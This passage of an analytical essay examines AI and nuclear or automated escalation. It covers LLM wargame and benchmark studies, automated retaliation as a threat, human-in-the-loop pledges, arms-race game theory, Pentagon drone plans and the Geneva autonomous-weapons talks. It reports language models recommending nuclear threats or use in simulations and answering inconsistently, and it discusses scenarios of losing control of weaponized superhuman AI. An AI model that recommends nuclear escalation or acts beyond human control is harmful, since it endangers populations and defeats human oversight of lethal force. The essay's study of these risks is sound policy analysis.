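Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without a contest. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent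 of its answers.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but very rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, but the gap suggests that the set-up strongly affects the results. Small changes also mattered. Models recommended nuclear options at an average rate of 31 percent when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Inconsistent answers to identical questions are harder to justify. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

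These results provide little evidence about flash war because neither study measured speed. In Payne's games, nothing happened until both sides had decided, and in the benchmark, no opponent responded. GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of Payne's games with a deadline and none of the open-ended ones, but the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for each decision. GPT-5.2 seems to have been reacting to the prospect of defeat.

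A flash war depends on how quickly each system responds, which weapons it has permission to fire, and how many exchanges occur before a person can intervene. Even a cautious model could take part in one if its owners connected it directly to weapons. Giving a general time to consider the advice reduces the harm an aggressive model does. The simulations are better evidence about AI as an adviser, the role VRYAN had in 1983, than about flash war. A model that changes its answer when asked again is a poor guide to whether to threaten nuclear war.

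### Automation as a deliberate threat

In the Overview's story, officials automate retaliation reluctantly and see the loss of control as a drawback. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader might want to give up control. Threatening a nuclear-armed country is hard because everyone knows that carrying out the threat could be suicidal. That danger would not stop a computer unless someone programmed it to take the danger into account. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

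To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

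In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey of 800 members of the public, automating the threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. A later survey of about 1,060 people, with less dramatic wording, found a similar effect on belief in the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions of the threat. Automation made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down, but they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

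The effects are modest, and people answering a survey have little at stake. Respondents were also told to assume that the system existed and was switched on, but in a real crisis Russia would have to convince NATO of both. A leader could claim that the system was on while secretly keeping control.

Even so, the experiments suggest that warning such a leader about malfunctions in automated systems may not help, because the risk of malfunction is part of what frightens the other side. Submarines that guarantee retaliation would weaken the defensive reason for automating, but not the incentive to automate in order to frighten an opponent. The trigger is also more dangerous than Dead Hand's, because aircraft take off far more often than nuclear weapons explode, so a system that watches for strike aircraft would have many more chances to make a mistake.

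*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar use of automation with conventional weapons. In one of its scenarios, leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming red lines into fleets of millions of drones. The drones attack on their own when someone crosses a line, and they overreact. Each counter-attack crosses another line, until the fighting kills almost everyone.

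This war can start with a real violation, without any false alarm. It is also slow enough for leaders to see what is happening and want to reverse it, but they fear looking weak. If red lines are hard-coded to trigger excessive retaliation, the conflict could plausibly escalate with each round. The step from there to near-extinction is much less convincing, because Critch and Tsimerman do not explain why leaders would keep worrying about their image while their own populations died, or why none of them could switch the drones off.

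### Human control of nuclear launch

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues call on nuclear-armed countries to promise that only people will order a launch. A US commission on AI had recommended this in 2021, and the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it together in November 2024, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

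Russia is the most important recent addition to the states that have pledged to keep human control over their nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that it had made no such pledge, but Russia's report to that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not made a similar commitment.

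Governments also have practical reasons to keep the promise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on, and that an opponent could try to manipulate its inputs. Leaders also tend to dislike giving up power.

But the pledges are vague. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what a human in the loop must be able to do, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major ones about enforcing the principle. Giving a person two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would satisfy most of the wording. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nobel laureates meeting in Chicago in 2025 therefore proposed ways to preserve decision time as well as human control.

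Most of the pledges also cover only nuclear weapons, while the fastest exchanges would involve cyberattacks and drones. Russia has called human control of AI weapons in general "an important constraint", but it opposes putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

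## The arms race said to drive automation

Governments that want to keep humans in control of their weapons may still give up that control if they expect a rival to do so first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover) is a failure to coordinate and stop AI races.

### Extinction or defeat

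The argument is based on a hypothetical case in which military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of "weaponized superhuman AIs", which could end in extinction. The leaders also estimate a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders might accept the 10 percent risk, because people at war often see the conflict as a struggle for existence.

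Neither number is a forecast. The closest thing to evidence is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war "between one out of three and even". If he did, he knowingly ran a risk well above 10 percent. But nuclear war in 1962 would not necessarily have killed everyone, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the crisis by making concessions, which the example does not include as an option.

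The example also leaves out the rival's choice. If the rival has automated, holding back does not remove the risk of extinction, and automating does not guarantee victory. In a simple game that includes this choice, two equal countries, A and B, are about to fight, and each must decide whether to automate. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and extinction −L, so an L of 4 means extinction is four times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Each country that automates adds an independent 10 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survives, a country that automated alone wins 99 percent of the time, and if both or neither automated, each wins half the time.

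| Choices | Chance that A wins | Chance of extinction | A's payoff | A's payoff if L is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A automates | 89.1% | 10% | 0.891 − 0.1L | 0.491 |
| Only B automates | 0.9% | 10% | 0.009 − 0.1L | −0.391 |
| Both automate | 40.5% | 19% | 0.405 − 0.19L | −0.355 |

If B automates, A does better by automating too when L is below 4.4, because 0.405 − 0.19L is then more than 0.009 − 0.1L. If B refrains, A does better by automating when L is below 3.91, because 0.891 − 0.1L is then more than 0.5.

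When L is below 3.91, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each gains by automating, whether or not the other does, but both would be better off if both refrained. When L is above 4.4, refraining is always the better choice, even against a rival that has automated. Between 3.91 and 4.4, each country does best by matching the other, so it refrains if it trusts its rival to refrain and automates if it doesn't. If L is 4, for example, A should refrain only if it is at least 80 percent sure that B will.

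Whether accepting the 10 percent risk is rational therefore depends on what a leader cares about. A dictator who expects to die after a defeat and cares about nobody else has an L near zero. L is far above 4.4 for anyone who gives much weight to future generations.

In the Overview's story, leaders would prefer that all sides automate less, but they distrust their adversaries. This fits the range in which the outcome depends on trust. Leaders in a prisoner's dilemma would have the same preference, but they would automate even against a rival they trusted completely, so distrust would not be their reason for doing it.

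The range from 3.91 to 4.4 is narrow only because the game assumes that war is coming anyway. If mutual restraint could also keep the peace, and each country valued that outcome at 0.8, the lower limit would fall from 3.91 to 0.91. The choice would then depend on trust for a much wider range of leaders.

### What would stop each kind of race

Hendrycks and colleagues call for coordination through informal agreements, international standards or treaties, ideally with strong verification and enforcement. They argue that cooperating would be rational for everyone because a destructive arms race benefits nobody. That is too optimistic for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by cheating. If L is 2, A gains about 0.19 by automating against a rival that honors the agreement, so deterring A would require a penalty equal to roughly a fifth of the value of victory.

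Where the outcome depends on trust, inspections might be enough without any penalty, because neither country wants to cheat if it can see the other complying. Where L is above 4.4, leaders do not need a treaty, but they need to know how large the risk is. A leader who thought that each country's automation carried only a 1 percent risk would automate at any L below about 48. If the risk were actually 10 percent, convincing that leader of this could achieve more than a treaty.

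### Misjudging who would win

In the game, both countries know their chances of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that real governments would. Rich states can spend more on new weapons but are not always the best at adopting them, and a weaker state may catch up quickly. Nobody has experience of a war between highly automated militaries.

Misjudging the odds could cause a war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 1 to each of them, and a war over it would cost each 0.1. If both expect even odds, each should accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.4, so the territory can be divided to satisfy both. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 0.6. The demands add up to 1.2, so no division can prevent the war.

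AI could make such disagreements more common. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explained why in an October 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Governments can count each other's ships and tanks, but it is very hard to tell without fighting whose software for controlling drone swarms is better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

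Scharre also sees ways AI could make war less likely. Better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, and drones over Ukraine have made it difficult for either army to gather troops for an assault. The United States detected and publicized Russia's preparations for its 2022 invasion. Russia invaded anyway, so exposing an attack does not necessarily correct an attacker's belief that it will succeed.

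Uncertainty can also make a cautious leader hold back. It causes wars mainly when leaders are too optimistic, and Scharre gives some reason to expect such optimism. People often overestimate what AI can do, and some Tesla drivers died because they trusted Autopilot too much. The Overview's claim about miscalculation is therefore plausible, but it depends more on overconfidence than on uncertainty.

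### Is there an arms race?

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, which requires two countries' rivalry to push defence spending above normal levels. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI made up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He prefers to call it an "adoption competition". Leading American and Chinese laboratories are perhaps six to 12 months apart, but he thinks the US military is five to ten years behind the laboratories in using what they produce, so a small lead in technology matters little.

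In April 2026, after the interview, the Pentagon asked Congress for nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225.9 million, according to Task & Purpose. That is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion request, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes as 42 percent larger than the current year's budget.

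The increase is less dramatic than it looks because the new figure covers all unmanned systems, whether or not they use much AI, and includes training and maintenance. It also combines work that the Pentagon previously managed separately, so it is not comparable with Scharre's 1 percent. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that most of the money depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress.

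The request would raise defence spending well above its recent level, but Scharre's definition also requires a rival to be the cause of the increase. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, instead justified the request at a briefing covered by DefenseScoop (2026) by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". A military could conclude that from the war in Ukraine even if China were spending nothing on drones.

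Spending is a poor measure of automated warfare in the narrow sense, because allowing an existing system to fire without human approval may cost almost nothing. Scharre does not consider current spending an arms race, but he fears an "arms race in speed" driven by the same feedback loop that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

Other critics argue that talk of a race is inaccurate and could start one. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that such a race is not yet evident. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China.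 They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may have an interest in exaggerating the threat. But they fear that China would feel compelled to race if the story became widely accepted.

In the game, a false story of this kind can come true, but only where each side's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. If L is 4, a rumour that raised A's estimate of the chance that B will automate from 10 to 25 percent would make A automate. If L is 2, A would automate whatever it heard, so correcting the story would not help.

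Both criticisms are about superintelligence, and China could ignore superintelligence while automating its navy. There is little evidence about China's military. Scharre has often heard people in Washington say that China will automate more readily because its rulers do not trust their people, but the serving and former Chinese officers he has spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. They might say that to an American whatever they believed. Scharre also worries that the Chinese military will deploy unreliable systems because it feels behind. Still, his conversations suggest that Washington may be overestimating how much China wants to automate.

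Rendall and colleagues still argue that a race would carry three risks for the United States: losing to China, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. Their account of the risk of war is close to the Overview's, but they add that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launches despite the current pledges. The incentives for an arms race appear to exist, but neither the United States nor China has clearly begun one over automatic retaliation.

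### From cooperation to deterrence

Hendrycks took up the problem again in 2025 in "Superintelligence Strategy", written with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three repeat the reasoning behind the 10 and 99 percent example. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

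The two papers propose different remedies, though. The Overview calls for cooperation between rivals because extinction threatens them all. "Superintelligence Strategy" relies heavily on deterrence, in which a state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence should expect them to sabotage the project. In the game, suppose that the threat of sabotage cut the chance of victory for a side that automated alone from 99 to 70 percent. Automating would then be worthwhile only if L were below 1.3 against a rival that refrained, or below 1.5 against one that automated. Leaders with an L of 2 would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, and would refrain even if they distrusted each other.

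Deterrence by sabotage requires a target that rivals can find and damage. A large data centre may be such a target, but a software change that lets a missile battery fire without approval is not. The strategy could therefore deter states from building superintelligence and still do little to prevent automatic retaliation.

Deterrence also leaves the problem of accidents unsolved. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized this in 2023, quoting Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary: "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Sabotage might even cause an accidental war if a government mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself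 at great speed. The threat would therefore be most believable when it was most dangerous to carry out.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The officials in charge set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials noted in their memo of 30 November that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

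The plan fits Scharre's idea of an adoption competition, since it is mostly an attempt to reorganize the military to use existing technology. The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. The mission statement does not name a rival or mention automatic retaliation. It is good evidence that the Pentagon wants to quickly expand automated warfare in the broad sense, but no evidence that it wants machines to decide when to strike back.

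A foreign government may not see the difference, because it can read the command's name and budget but cannot see which actions the drones' software may take without approval. If that government is already unsure whether to trust the United States, the announcement could push it to automate. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by explaining which decisions it will leave to people, though rivals would want some way to check the explanation.

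Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows helped to defeat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War. The example fits the Overview's warning that better weapons do not guarantee security, because opponents adapt.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most of them favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision required consensus. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported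 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), so the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and left its legal status open.

The UN talks on AI killer robots now have a deadline and a task. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, expects them to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under restrictions. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), was therefore a little harsh in describing the effort to set rules as having "run aground".

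An arms race would make the United States and Russia reluctant to accept limits, but their reluctance is weak evidence of one. A country that finds autonomous weapons useful might resist limits even if it had no rival, and Russia is already using such weapons in Ukraine. The consensus rule also lets one government block what almost all the others want, so the weak wording is poor evidence of how many countries feel trapped in a race. The majority's support for binding rules is not strong evidence against a race either, because a country without the technology gives up little by promising not to use it.

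Whether an agreement is legally binding may matter less than whether countries can verify compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a binding treaty would fail if countries could cheat secretly. If the outcome depends on trust instead, a non-binding agreement could work as long as each side could see that the other was complying. Verification would be difficult because a drone may look the same whether or not a person is controlling it, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. The talks also concern only lethal autonomous weapons, so even a strong agreement might not cover automated cyberattacks or a computer authorized to launch ordinary missiles.

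Countries can cooperate on safety without trusting each other. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a model for sharing AI safety research, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. In automated warfare, methods for catching false alarms would be an obvious thing to share.

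However, safer machines could tempt countries to automate more. Suppose L is 6 and shared research cuts the extinction risk from each country's automation from 10 to 5 percent. Both countries would refrain at 10 percent but automate at 5 percent, so the total risk would rise from zero to almost 10 percent. Sharing safety methods is therefore safest when countries also agree on which decisions they will not automate.
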